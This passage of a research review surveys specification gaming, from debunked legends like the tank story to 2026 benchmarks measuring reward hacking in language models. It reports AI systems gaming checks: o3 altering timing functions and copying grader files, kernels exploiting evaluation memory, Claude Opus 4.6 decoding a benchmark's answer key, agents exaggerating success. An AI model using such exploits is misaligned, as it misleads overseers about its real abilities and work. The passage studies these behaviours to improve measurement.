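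A warning about a story can also disappear between versions. In their 1992 article, the Dreyfus brothers introduced the story as "the legend of" an early application of neural networks. In Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year, almost the same passage appears without those words, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the story.

Branwen found a real project on recognising tanks. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford designed a layered network to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which stopped the team from publishing the results. Neither his recollection nor a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall mentions a failure.

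The team's method also makes the usual explanation unlikely. An early report on the project describes processing the photographs with a Laplacian, an operation that compares each point in an image with its neighbours. In its simplest form, it replaces a point of brightness p, whose four neighbours have brightness a, b, c and d, with

(a + b + c + d) − 4p

If the whole picture becomes brighter by an amount k, the result is

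(a + b + c + d + 4k) − 4(p + k) = (a + b + c + d) − 4p

The extra brightness cancels out, so a network given only the processed picture cannot use it to distinguish a sunny day from a cloudy one. The operation would not remove sharp shadows, so it doesn't rule out every version of the story. However, Branwen notes that the team seems to have taken its photographs under similar lighting.

The most likely origin of the tank story is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised at a meeting in Los Angeles. In a 2013 email, he wrote that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, a speaker at the meeting had described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He didn't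 claim that anyone had tested this.

Branwen suggests that people in the audience repeated the remark because it made a good point about method, and that a possible flaw was retold as an actual one. Kanal's team might have corrected the story by publishing more about their system, but the Army had classified the results. Later storytellers added missing details, such as how the researchers discovered the mistake. A version eventually reached Dreyfus, whose book spread it widely.

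This explanation is plausible but not certain. It depends on one man's memory of a remark he made half a century earlier. It also assumes that the talk was about Kanal's project, but the two descriptions don't match well. Fredkin remembered a "random net" and a pair of pictures, while Kanal's team used statistical methods to set the weights of their network. Branwen's case against the usual story doesn't depend on these details, because nobody has produced a record of the failed test.

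### Does it matter whether a good example is true?

Fraser ended his version by saying that the story might be apocryphal but that this "doesn't really matter", because it illustrated the problem perfectly. The underlying mistake is real. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made it in a project to identify 54 classes of insects. His team kept the specimens in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol around the insects and differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the image regions that influenced its answers showed that those answers depended on the bubbles rather than the insects.

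Branwen rejects Fraser's argument, partly because a legend can't show how common or serious a problem is and because engineers developing tools to detect such mistakes need real examples to test them on. Dietterich's insect case includes details that the tank legend can't provide, such as how the pattern got into the photographs and which diagnostic tool exposed it. The legend may also make people complacent by suggesting that neural networks fail in obvious and amusing ways. Branwen therefore recommends replacing it with documented cases and lists dozens, including many that Krakovna later used.

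### Wolves in the snow

A similar story about animals does have a source, which shows that the researchers caused the failure on purpose. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) tested LIME, a method that explains an individual prediction by showing which parts of the input influenced it. They needed a bad classifier to find out whether such explanations help people recognize one.

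The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed 27 people ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, on a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten people trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

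In a 2017 article on machine learning, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk retold this as the story of a neural network that had "learned incorrectly" because its pictures showed wolves on snow and dogs on grass. Branwen points out that the paper Nikolaychuk cited says the researchers trained the classifier badly on purpose, as a test.

The retelling was wrong even though it cited the paper, but the citation made the error easy to correct, because anyone with doubts can check one section of the paper. Checking the tank story took years of searching, and the answer is still only probable.

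### How documented cases change

Even the cases in the collections have changed as people summarised them. The table compares early accounts of five cases with later versions.

| Case | Early account | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Circled its starting point | Circled the goal |
| Food and poison | The network had one input for each food | The network ignored features of "input images" |
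| Road Runner | Died to replay part of a level that paid more points | Died to avoid losing in the next level |
| Suffocating creatures | Gained energy by suffocating themselves | Produced offspring to eat |
| CoastRunners boat | Followed the game's own score | Followed a shaping reward, or collected power-ups |

Branwen's summary of the experiment wrongly puts the goal at the centre of the bicycle's circles, and Krakovna's list, which credits Branwen, repeats the error. This removes the explanation for the circling, because the agent earned its reward on the part of each lap that took it closer to the goal. If it had circled with the goal at the centre, its distance would never have changed and it would have earned nothing for progress.

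The account of the food and poison experiment changed in two steps. The simulated organisms never saw a picture. Lehman and colleagues used a poisonous mushroom as an example to make the task easier to imagine, and compared the networks to a blind person who could identify such mushrooms by colour. In Krakovna's list, the networks classify mushrooms and fail to learn from images. The list also cites the published 2015 paper as the original source, but that paper reports the corrected experiment, not the exploit.

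In the Atari game Road Runner, the agent learned to die at a precise moment near the end of the first level. According to a write-up by William Saunders and colleagues, which Branwen quotes, this let it repeat part of that level, where it could earn more points than on the second. The list's explanation, that it wanted to avoid losing in level 2, makes the agent sound afraid of failure, whereas in the original account it died because doing so earned more points.

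The suffocating creatures come from an evolution simulation game whose programmer had to remove a survival strategy in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. The 69-entry copy keeps the right title and programmer, but its text describes a different simulation, in which parents ate their young. The copyist may have made this error. The copy also improves an entry from the earlier list, about a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass for ever, by explaining that the game was tic-tac-toe.

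People who know the field well have changed the story of the boat, the best-known case, in retelling it. In OpenAI's account, the agent trained on the game's own score. In the DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues write that it "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks, which suggests that the researchers had added a reward, though OpenAI mentions no such addition. The lesson of DeepMind's version is to design extra rewards more carefully, while the lesson of OpenAI's is that a score written for human players may not measure what a researcher assumes.

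*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, changes the story again. In its version, the boat goes round in circles "collecting powerups", which in most games are items that make a player stronger. The passage cites the DeepMind post, not OpenAI's.

### A laboratory boat in a database of incidents

The boat also appears in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI systems. Its editors work from published reports and apply standard categories, so users can compare very different events. The boat's entry, *Incident 65*, is based on a single report, OpenAI's own post.

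The standard categories fit this case badly. The entry lists OpenAI as the system's developer, its deployer and the party it harmed. But the researchers trained the agent for an internal benchmark, and their post calls its behaviour "harmless and amusing" in the context of a video game. The entry dates the incident to 22 December 2016, the day after the post appeared, although the post doesn't date the run.

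One set of labels on the page places the risk "post-deployment", or after a system has gone into use, and describes the boat as an AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although it was pursuing the score its designers had given it. These labels are marked on the page as machine-assigned. Another set correctly identifies the problem as one of specification. A careful reader of the page can therefore see what went wrong, but anyone who downloads the database and counts the post-deployment incidents will include a laboratory experiment that was never deployed.

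### Which errors each method catches

Asking the experimenters is a good defence against legends. If Lehman and colleagues had asked for the tank story, they could not have included it unless someone came forward as the person who trained the network. Asking is also the only one of these methods that can uncover unpublished results, such as Punch's carbon atoms. But readers often have nothing to check the testimony against. If Feldt or Ofria misremembered a detail after many years, a co-author who had not been in the laboratory would be unlikely to notice.

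Links to sources do little to check unpublished stories, but they let anyone correct a published one without help from the people involved. Correct accounts of the bicycle, the boat and the wolves were available when people retold those stories wrongly. The links didn't prevent the errors because people often summarised a case from an earlier summary. Readers can submit new cases through Krakovna's public form, and can follow old links and submit corrections, but neither option guarantees that anyone will compare an entry with its source.

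A third-party curator has no stake in the experiment and can describe every case in the same terms. This helps most when several independent reports cover an event, because the curator can compare them. When there is only one report, as with the boat, the curator has no more evidence than any other reader, but must still fill in parts of the standard form that the report doesn't cover, such as who was harmed.

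Most of the errors in these collections concern how or why something happened, not whether it happened. The boat and the bicycle, for example, both did circle. The collections are therefore a fairly reliable guide to which behaviours researchers have reported, at least where an entry has a first-hand source, but a poor substitute for the original when the mechanism matters. A designer who took the bicycle entry literally might try to stop an agent from circling its goal but leave in place the one-sided reward that encouraged the circling.

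## What do the collected stories prove, and what has measurement added?

A single well-documented case proves that specification gaming can happen. OpenAI's boat, for example, shows that a system can get a high score without doing the task. The collections add variety, with cases from evolved creatures, game-playing agents, automatic program repair and Murphy's search through button presses. These systems had little code in common, and the faults they exploited ranged from a badly chosen measure to a collision bug. No single algorithm or type of mistake can explain all the cases, so the most likely cause is the one thing the systems shared, a search for a high score.

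Krakovna also argues that the length of her list matters. She found that people who hear one example often reply that the designer could simply close that loophole. She argues that any one loophole can seem obvious in hindsight but fifty seem much less so, and that a long list therefore makes it easier to see that closing loopholes one at a time won't work in general.

A rough calculation supports her. If a designer has a 95% chance of foreseeing each loophole, independently of the others, the chance of foreseeing all fifty is 0.95^50, or about 8%. However, the fifty loopholes come from nearly as many tasks, and no designer had to close them all. Experiments in which one task had several loopholes support her better. Krcah's creatures and Ofria's organisms both exploited the original test and then the corrected one. The list shows that designers in general can't rely on foresight, but it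 doesn't show how many loopholes a typical task has.

### Fifty cases out of how many?

None of the collections records how many experiments went as planned, so nobody can use the cases to calculate how often gaming occurs. The 62 entries in the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list would give a rate of 6.2% if they came from 1,000 comparable experiments, but 0.006% if they came from a million.

The count of cases is unreliable too, because people choose which ones to tell. Lehman and colleagues picked their "greatest hits" from the submissions. They write that a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. This is an informed guess, and they suggest a survey to measure how often surprises occur. Krakovna thinks her list caught on partly because it is fun to read, which also makes readers likely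 to send her the funny cases.

This kind of selection can reverse a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that simple systems game their objectives 100 times, while more capable systems do it 300 times but more subtly. Half of the simple systems' cases are visible and amusing enough that someone reports them, but only a tenth of the more capable systems' cases are reported. A list would then contain 50 cases from the simple systems and 30 from the more capable ones, although the more capable ones gamed their objectives three times as often.

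The stories are also weak evidence about harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on misspecified objectives, observes that the documented examples typically produced benign behaviour. That could mean gaming is usually harmless, or only that researchers mostly watched for it in games and simulations, where nothing valuable was at stake.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

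Counting cases also requires agreement on what qualifies as gaming. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage in under two minutes, so they used a simulator to prepare a library of gaits in advance. An evolutionary algorithm sorted the gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground and searched for the fastest gait for each combination of these fractions.

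The team thought the simulated robot could not walk if none of its six feet ever touched the ground, but the algorithm found a gait that worked. Lehman and colleagues report that the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

They classify this as an unexpected but valid solution, which fits the team's purpose. A robot with damaged feet could use a gait that doesn't need feet, so the intended value (U) was high as well as the measured score (R). If another designer had penalised foot contact to make a robot tread lightly, the same behaviour could have earned the same R, but the designer would have rejected it and the case would count as gaming.

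Even the claim that the feet never touched the ground depends on a detail of the scoring. The experimenters ignored the first few tenths of a second, to measure the settled gait rather than the starting position. The robot met the 0% requirement only because of this rule.

The stories prove that specification gaming exists even if one disputed robot is left out. Disputed cases matter more when estimating how often gaming happens, because two people who classify them differently will get different totals from the same stories.

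### A warning from research on apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make the most detailed case against relying on anecdotes. They criticize research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't share. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

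The ape researchers wrote down impressive moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, recorded every interaction and reviewed the videos. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. One of Nim's "sentences" consisted of 16 signs, all repeated requests for an orange. The apes may simply have learned to keep signing until a treat arrived, which Summerfield and colleagues liken to reward hacking.

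Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in studies of AI. One study reported that language models hacked a chess program to win. OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which they accept as good evidence. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to report how often and under what circumstances a behaviour occurs, and to compare it with a control condition.

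Their criticism applies only partly to specification gaming. They don't dispute that it happens, and they cite the literature on it as a reason to think scheming is possible. A claim of gaming is also easier to support, because it needs evidence about R and U but not about hidden intentions.

Chance is also a weaker explanation for the older cases. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in. A single wrong call could be a mistake, and only a pattern would suggest cheating. An evolved behaviour has usually shown such a pattern already, because it had to beat its rivals over many generations. A single transcript from a language model could be a chance result, because the model's output is partly random. The criticism is therefore stronger against recent anecdotes about language models than against Sims's creatures.

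Summerfield and colleagues also respond to objections they expect. One is that anecdotes are enough for anyone worried about the worst case. They reply that an anecdote can point to a risk, but without replication nobody knows whether it reflects a lasting tendency. Another is that the stakes justify accepting any kind of evidence. They reply that lowering the standard for alarming conclusions encourages groupthink and could discredit the whole field. They concede that AI models, unlike apes, become more capable every few months, so waiting for every possible control could make a study obsolete.

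The objection about worst cases has some force. If a single failure would be disastrous, proof that it can happen is a good reason to take precautions. But a developer with limited time has to decide which failures to prevent first, which requires knowing how often each one happens.

### Early experiments with deliberately flawed rewards

Before researchers measured gaming in language models, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested it in smaller agents in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them separately on the true objective. In most experiments they varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

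In one traffic task, the true aim was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. With invented numbers, suppose that 21 cars all travel at 20 metres per second if the car merges. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 can travel at 25. The average speed is then

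(20 × 25 + 0) / 21 ≈ 23.8 metres per second

The proxy rises, although one passenger never gets to work.

The true score fell in five of the nine cases as the agents became more capable, and in four of these it dropped abruptly at a particular network size. Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of these drops. In a Riverraid task, by contrast, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while firing as little as possible, and larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true score. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe.

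Unlike the stories, these experiments compared weaker and stronger agents on the same task. But Pan and colleagues designed the nine proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary reward functions fail.

### Counting exploits by language models

By 2026, several groups had built test suites to measure how often finished language models game a task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* uses eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The information given to the model shows that an automatic check will look only for an answer in the right format. The model games the task if it makes up an answer without mentioning that the file is empty.

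A customer-service setting includes the kind of control that Summerfield's team asked for. The model talks to a friendly customer and a hostile one, and should give both a link for rating its service. The gaming rate is how much more often the model omits the link for the hostile customer than for the friendly one, so random omissions mostly cancel out. But the researchers count a negative difference as zero, so a model that omits the link at random will still score slightly above zero on average.

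Every model gamed the specification in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems such as those in mathematics and coding. Gaming rates rose by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that started at 10% would end up between 13.2% and 27%. The 32% rise came from a pair whose earlier model had already learned from other models' written reasoning, and the other three pairs rose by at least 56%.

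Averaged over the models, the increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase probably reflects greater ability rather than greater inclination, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in complicated tasks to exploit them.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through computer logs. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring, and a program searched the record of each model's commands for exploits. In one run, o3 had to extract identification codes from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. The model found a file meant for the grader that already contained the codes and copied them in two steps.

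The copied codes were correct, so Thaman records correctness and exploitation separately. Like the elbow-walking robot, this run is hard to classify without knowing the purpose. It has a low U for somebody testing whether o3 can analyse logs, but a high U for somebody who only needs the codes.

Exploit rates ranged from 0%, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The 0% rates don't show that the Claude models never exploit, because each model produced only about 275 scored results, and a model with a true rate of 1.3% would have roughly a 3% chance of showing no exploits in that many. When Thaman made the honest work harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, the two Claude models exploited 1.8% and 1.2% of the tasks. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder versions.

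The rates for single types of job are less reliable. Ten instances of a six-step job give 60 results, so one exploit would produce a rate of 1.7%. The lowest published non-zero rate for one type is 0.3%, which can't come from a simple count of those results. The large gaps between models don't depend on the rates for single types.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits so that software could detect when a model used them. They took 21 text games and gave each model access to a set of files. In the word-guessing game Wordle, one file contained the answer. Another revealed a bug that made the game accept a shorter word and fill in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into them.

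Average hack rates for the 12 models ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%, but a model's use of one kind of exploit poorly predicted its use of another. GPT-5.4 never opened a file containing a solution, yet it used the planted bugs in 28% of attempts. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of attempts but altered them in 5.7%.

Roth and colleagues admit that some of these hacks may be innocent. The Wordle instructions don't forbid opening other files, and a model may open one out of curiosity. So they tested three models on series of ten Wordle games, with memory of the earlier games. Once a model had read the answer file, it almost always did so again, which suggests a habit rather than a single lapse.

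### Why the rates are hard to compare

Studies that report a hacking rate can still use different denominators. Roth and colleagues count a series of three games as hacked if the model hacks at least one of them. If a model hacked each game independently with a probability of 10%, the rate for the series would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, shows how much a measured hacking rate depends on which runs researchers include. Of 178 judged runs by the model Kimi K2.5, 99 contained no experiments at all. Of the other 79, 37 (46.8%) involved hacking. If none of the 99 empty runs counted as hacking, the rate over all 178 was about 21%.

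*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures hacking without judging individual runs. It gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to a whole operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that checked the features in combination. The hacking score is the difference between the two pass rates. That difference can also reflect a lack of skill, because an honest programmer could also write features that work separately but fail together.

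| Study | What the researchers count | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Steps or chains of steps with an exploit in the command log | 0% to 13.9%, by model |
| Roth and colleagues | Series of three games with at least one planted hack | 8.5% to 28.5%, by model |
| *BAITBENCH* | Judges' decisions that a submitted solution is a hack | 16.3% to 82.5%, by type of task |
| Zhao and colleagues | Difference between visible and hidden test results | Larger for smaller models |

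Errors in detection can also distort a rate. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined eleven public datasets, each with its own way of labelling reward hacking, and asked language models to pick out the hacks. One of the best detectors wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest responses. If p is the true share of hacks, t the share of hacks the detector catches and f the share of honest responses it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

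measured rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that 1% of responses are hacks, the detector catches 90% of them, and its false positive rate f is 3.5%. The measured rate of hacking is then about 4.4%, and roughly four out of five flagged responses are honest. The four strongest detectors that Quan and colleagues could compare on every source were also 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tasks with tools. Much of the current concern is about such tasks.

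### Hacking that was hard to produce on purpose

A list of failures leaves out experiments in which a system could have gamed its objective but didn't. *Investigating reward hacking*, an undated report by the research group EleutherAI, describes one. To study how hacking develops, the group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. It then trained Qwen 3 models on them with reinforcement learning and tried many variations.

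The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless their instructions told them to look for exploits. The gap between the exploitable checker's score and a secure checker's score grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even that gap overstated the hacking, because some of it came from real attempts at the task that were faulty but that a weak checker had accepted.

EleutherAI then trained models directly on examples of 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find these exploits, but GPT-OSS was much more inclined to use them.

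EleutherAI's experiments show that a system doesn't always learn an exploit within a given amount of training, even when there is a loophole and a reward for using it. This is consistent with the finding that reasoning training increases gaming, because the models in that comparison had been through their developers' full training, while EleutherAI ran shorter experiments on models small enough for its budget.

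### Do abler systems game more?

MIRI describes the evidence on whether more capable models hack more as mixed. It reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, found that they do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that nobody can pass honestly, gave a similar result, except for Anthropic's Claude models. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with smaller models showing larger gaps.

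The game results show little connection between how often a model hacks and how often it wins without hacking. The correlation, calculated from the averages that Roth and colleagues publish, is about 0.33. Without Gemma, the model that won least often, it falls to about 0.08.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studies models that reach answers to science questions by shortcuts instead of solving them. Weaker models took shortcuts more often when they were stuck, with a correlation of −0.86 between accuracy and this tendency. But stronger models' shortcuts more often led to answers that the grader accepted. The share of answers that gain undeserved credit is

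share = P(stuck) × P(shortcut if stuck) × P(accepted if shortcut)

Suppose a weak model is stuck on 80% of questions, takes a shortcut on half of those and succeeds with a tenth of its shortcuts. A strong model is stuck on 40%, takes a shortcut on 30% of those and succeeds with 40% of its shortcuts. The weak model takes shortcuts on 40% of all questions and the strong one on 12%, but the strong one gets undeserved credit on 4.8% of all questions and the weak one on 4%. Which model hacks more depends on whether we count shortcuts taken or undeserved credit.

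Hack rates vary more consistently with task difficulty than with model ability. They mostly rose as the puzzles in Roth and colleagues' games became harder, as they did with Thaman's harder jobs. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain answers instead of deriving them, mostly on the hardest problems. A more capable model finds fewer tasks too hard but is better at finding shortcuts, so greater ability could raise or lower the hack rate. But PHYBench, one of the hardest benchmarks in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, had the lowest hack rate, possibly because its answers are formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

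Training also matters. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed similar shares of the tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, yet their exploit rates were 0.6% and 13.9%. R1-Zero's later training used only reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on examples. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

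### What became of the claims

Measurement confirmed that gaming occurs in different kinds of systems, even when their designers are careful. Language models from every major developer tested did it in carefully built tasks. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly banning hacking lowered the rate for all five models they tested but didn't bring it to zero. Pan's experiments also confirmed that a system can look safe until it becomes a little more capable.

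EleutherAI's models were slow to learn to hack, so the idea that a search will always find the loophole needs correcting. Closing loopholes can also work, contrary to the strongest reading of Krakovna's argument, that it is hopeless. Thaman made a few general changes, such as protecting the grader's files and checking each step, and the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no loss of successful work. The fix may not last, however. In *Coding or Cheating?*, models in a similarly hardened environment kept looking, first in the project's history, then in deleted data and finally across the whole file system.

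When Krakovna reviewed her list, she knew of no real case in which an agent had gained control of the channel that delivers its reward, probably because agents could do little at the time. That observation is now out of date. Current models can edit files and run programs, and tampering with evaluation code or data was one of o3's two main types of exploit in Thaman's tests.

Nobody has settled how often specification gaming happens in ordinary use, or how much harm it does. In a study cited by MIRI, the research organisation Transluce searched real sessions between programmers and coding agents for cases where the agents exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It judged nearly 2% of the sessions severe. However, not every exaggeration is specification gaming, and the figure covers only one kind of work.

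## Are such failures still found by accident?

The test suites of 2026 were designed to catch models gaming a task, but many recent cases still turned up during other work, such as measuring a new model's abilities or investigating complaints about a chatbot's style.

### Odd scores in tests of ability

METR, a research nonprofit, assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. In 2025 it spent 15 days testing early versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to find out how long a task they could complete on their own. OpenAI summarised the results in the models' system card, which describes their abilities and risks. METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability. It also detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's attempts.

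Rates for individual tasks varied widely around that average. In one task, o3 had to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs (21%), it tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timing functions to record almost no time, and got implausibly high scores. METR gave successful hacks a score of 0 because the cheating would otherwise have raised its estimate of what o3 could do.

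Later that year METR was checking whether another OpenAI model, GPT-5, deliberately underperformed in tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI models reviewed GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but it also turned up many cases of cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a study of reward hacking in programming, gives METR's count as 18 of 789 attempts, or 2.3%.

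A software engineer repeated one of METR's findings about o3 in a week, as a course project. The task, described in *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, was to speed up a script that gives a language model further training. The score depended only on how long the script took, provided that the new model's weights, its adjustable numbers, stayed close to those of a reference model. If w is a weight in the new model and r the same weight in the reference, a solution was valid when

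sum of |w − r| < 5.3

A script that skips the training and copies the reference model has a sum of 0 and takes almost no time. METR had seen hacking in nearly every run of this task, and o3 hacked all ten of the engineer's runs.

Telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the hacking to three of ten runs. If the warning had no effect, the chance of all seven honest runs falling in the warned group would be less than 0.2%. But the engineer relied on a language model to judge the runs, and had tested that judge on only a few examples.

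METR had less success when it changed the wording of its instructions. In figures that MIRI reproduces, the hacking rate was 80% with the original instructions and still 80% with the request "Please do not cheat". It was 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

By 2026, hacking could make an evaluation's results unreliable. MIRI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

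### Fast programs that did nothing

In February 2025 Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and an evolutionary algorithm to rewrite AI software as kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip, and to search for faster ones. Sakana reported improvements on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52 times, but some operations ran at least 50 times faster.

Outsiders tested Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer" and could not confirm the claimed speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a news article updated on 24 February, quotes the company's admission that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases.

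KernelBench, the public test set that Sakana used, had a fault that fits this description. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained a language model on the same tasks, explains the fault. The harness ran the candidate immediately after a correct reference program, and the candidate received the memory where the reference program had just left its answer. A candidate that computed only part of the answer would still pass, because the rest was already there.

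Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that the Stanford group behind the test set found programs that passed without computing anything. Years earlier, Weimer had advised programmers to ask whether an empty program could pass each of their tests, and that question would have exposed this fault. A follow-up to Sakana's work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of cheating kernels with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

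A graphics chip's maximum speed provides another check. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion of them per second in the number format concerned, so the job needs at least

137 billion / 990 trillion ≈ 0.00014 seconds

or 0.14 milliseconds. A program that appears to finish sooner must be skipping work, or the timer must be wrong.

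Checking run times against the chip's top speed catches only extreme cases. Suppose an honest program reaches 30% of that speed and takes 0.46 milliseconds. A program that computes only half of the answer at the same rate takes 0.23 milliseconds. It looks twice as fast, but its time is still well above the shortest the chip allows. Scaling Intelligence Lab therefore recommends that people carefully inspect high-scoring programs even after every automated check.

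Some of the tasks could also be solved without doing the computation. Softmax, a common operation in neural networks, turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so if a task asks for their average, the answer for a list of n numbers is always 1/n. A program that returned this constant would be correct and extremely fast, but a researcher would learn nothing from it about the system's skill at writing kernels. METR's quality filters removed 43 tasks from KernelBench for this and other weaknesses.

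Sakana released its best kernels with its report, and outsiders who ran them found the false speed-ups within weeks. They could not have run an unpublished experiment such as Punch's search for new forms of carbon.

### A model that identified its test

The fast kernels were caught because their numbers were implausible, but Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp did not look odd. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic used it to measure how well the model searched, both alone and in a team where one agent assigned work to others.

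Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists a correction from 6 March, when the company lowered the team's score from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved method of detecting cheating had flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so the correction removed only 3 of 1,266 answers.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model decoded the benchmark's answer key in two tasks and tried but failed in another 16. These attempts are why the case became well known.

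In both successful cases, the model started with an ordinary search. One of these searches involved about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, the model began to reason about the question itself, which was so specific that it looked like part of a test. It went through known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, then found the encrypted answers and decoded them. In one task it confirmed the decoded answer with a normal web search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

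The failed attempts ran into technical obstacles such as a login requirement. In four cases, the model switched from looking for the answer to looking for the benchmark, and never gave a usable answer. These runs were attempts at gaming but don't meet the definition, because the measured score (R) was as low as the intended value (U).

The Decoder also gives rates for such cases, 0.87% for the team and 0.24% for the model alone. These rates correspond to the 11 and 3 unintended solutions in Anthropic's corrections, so they appear to include ordinary leaked answers. The two decoded answers alone would give a rate of 0.16%.

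Anthropic regards the 18 attempts as a reproducible pattern, since each run arrived at the strategy independently. It does not treat the behaviour as a safety failure, because nobody had restricted how the model could search. The model didn't disobey, but its two successes were still specification gaming. Anthropic wanted to measure skill at finding information on the web, and decoding an answer key doesn't demonstrate that skill.

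The discovery was only partly an accident, because Anthropic already expected models to come across leaked answers. For another benchmark, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript for signs that a model had found leaked answers, and people then reviewed whatever it flagged.

### Goblins and the "Nerdy" reward

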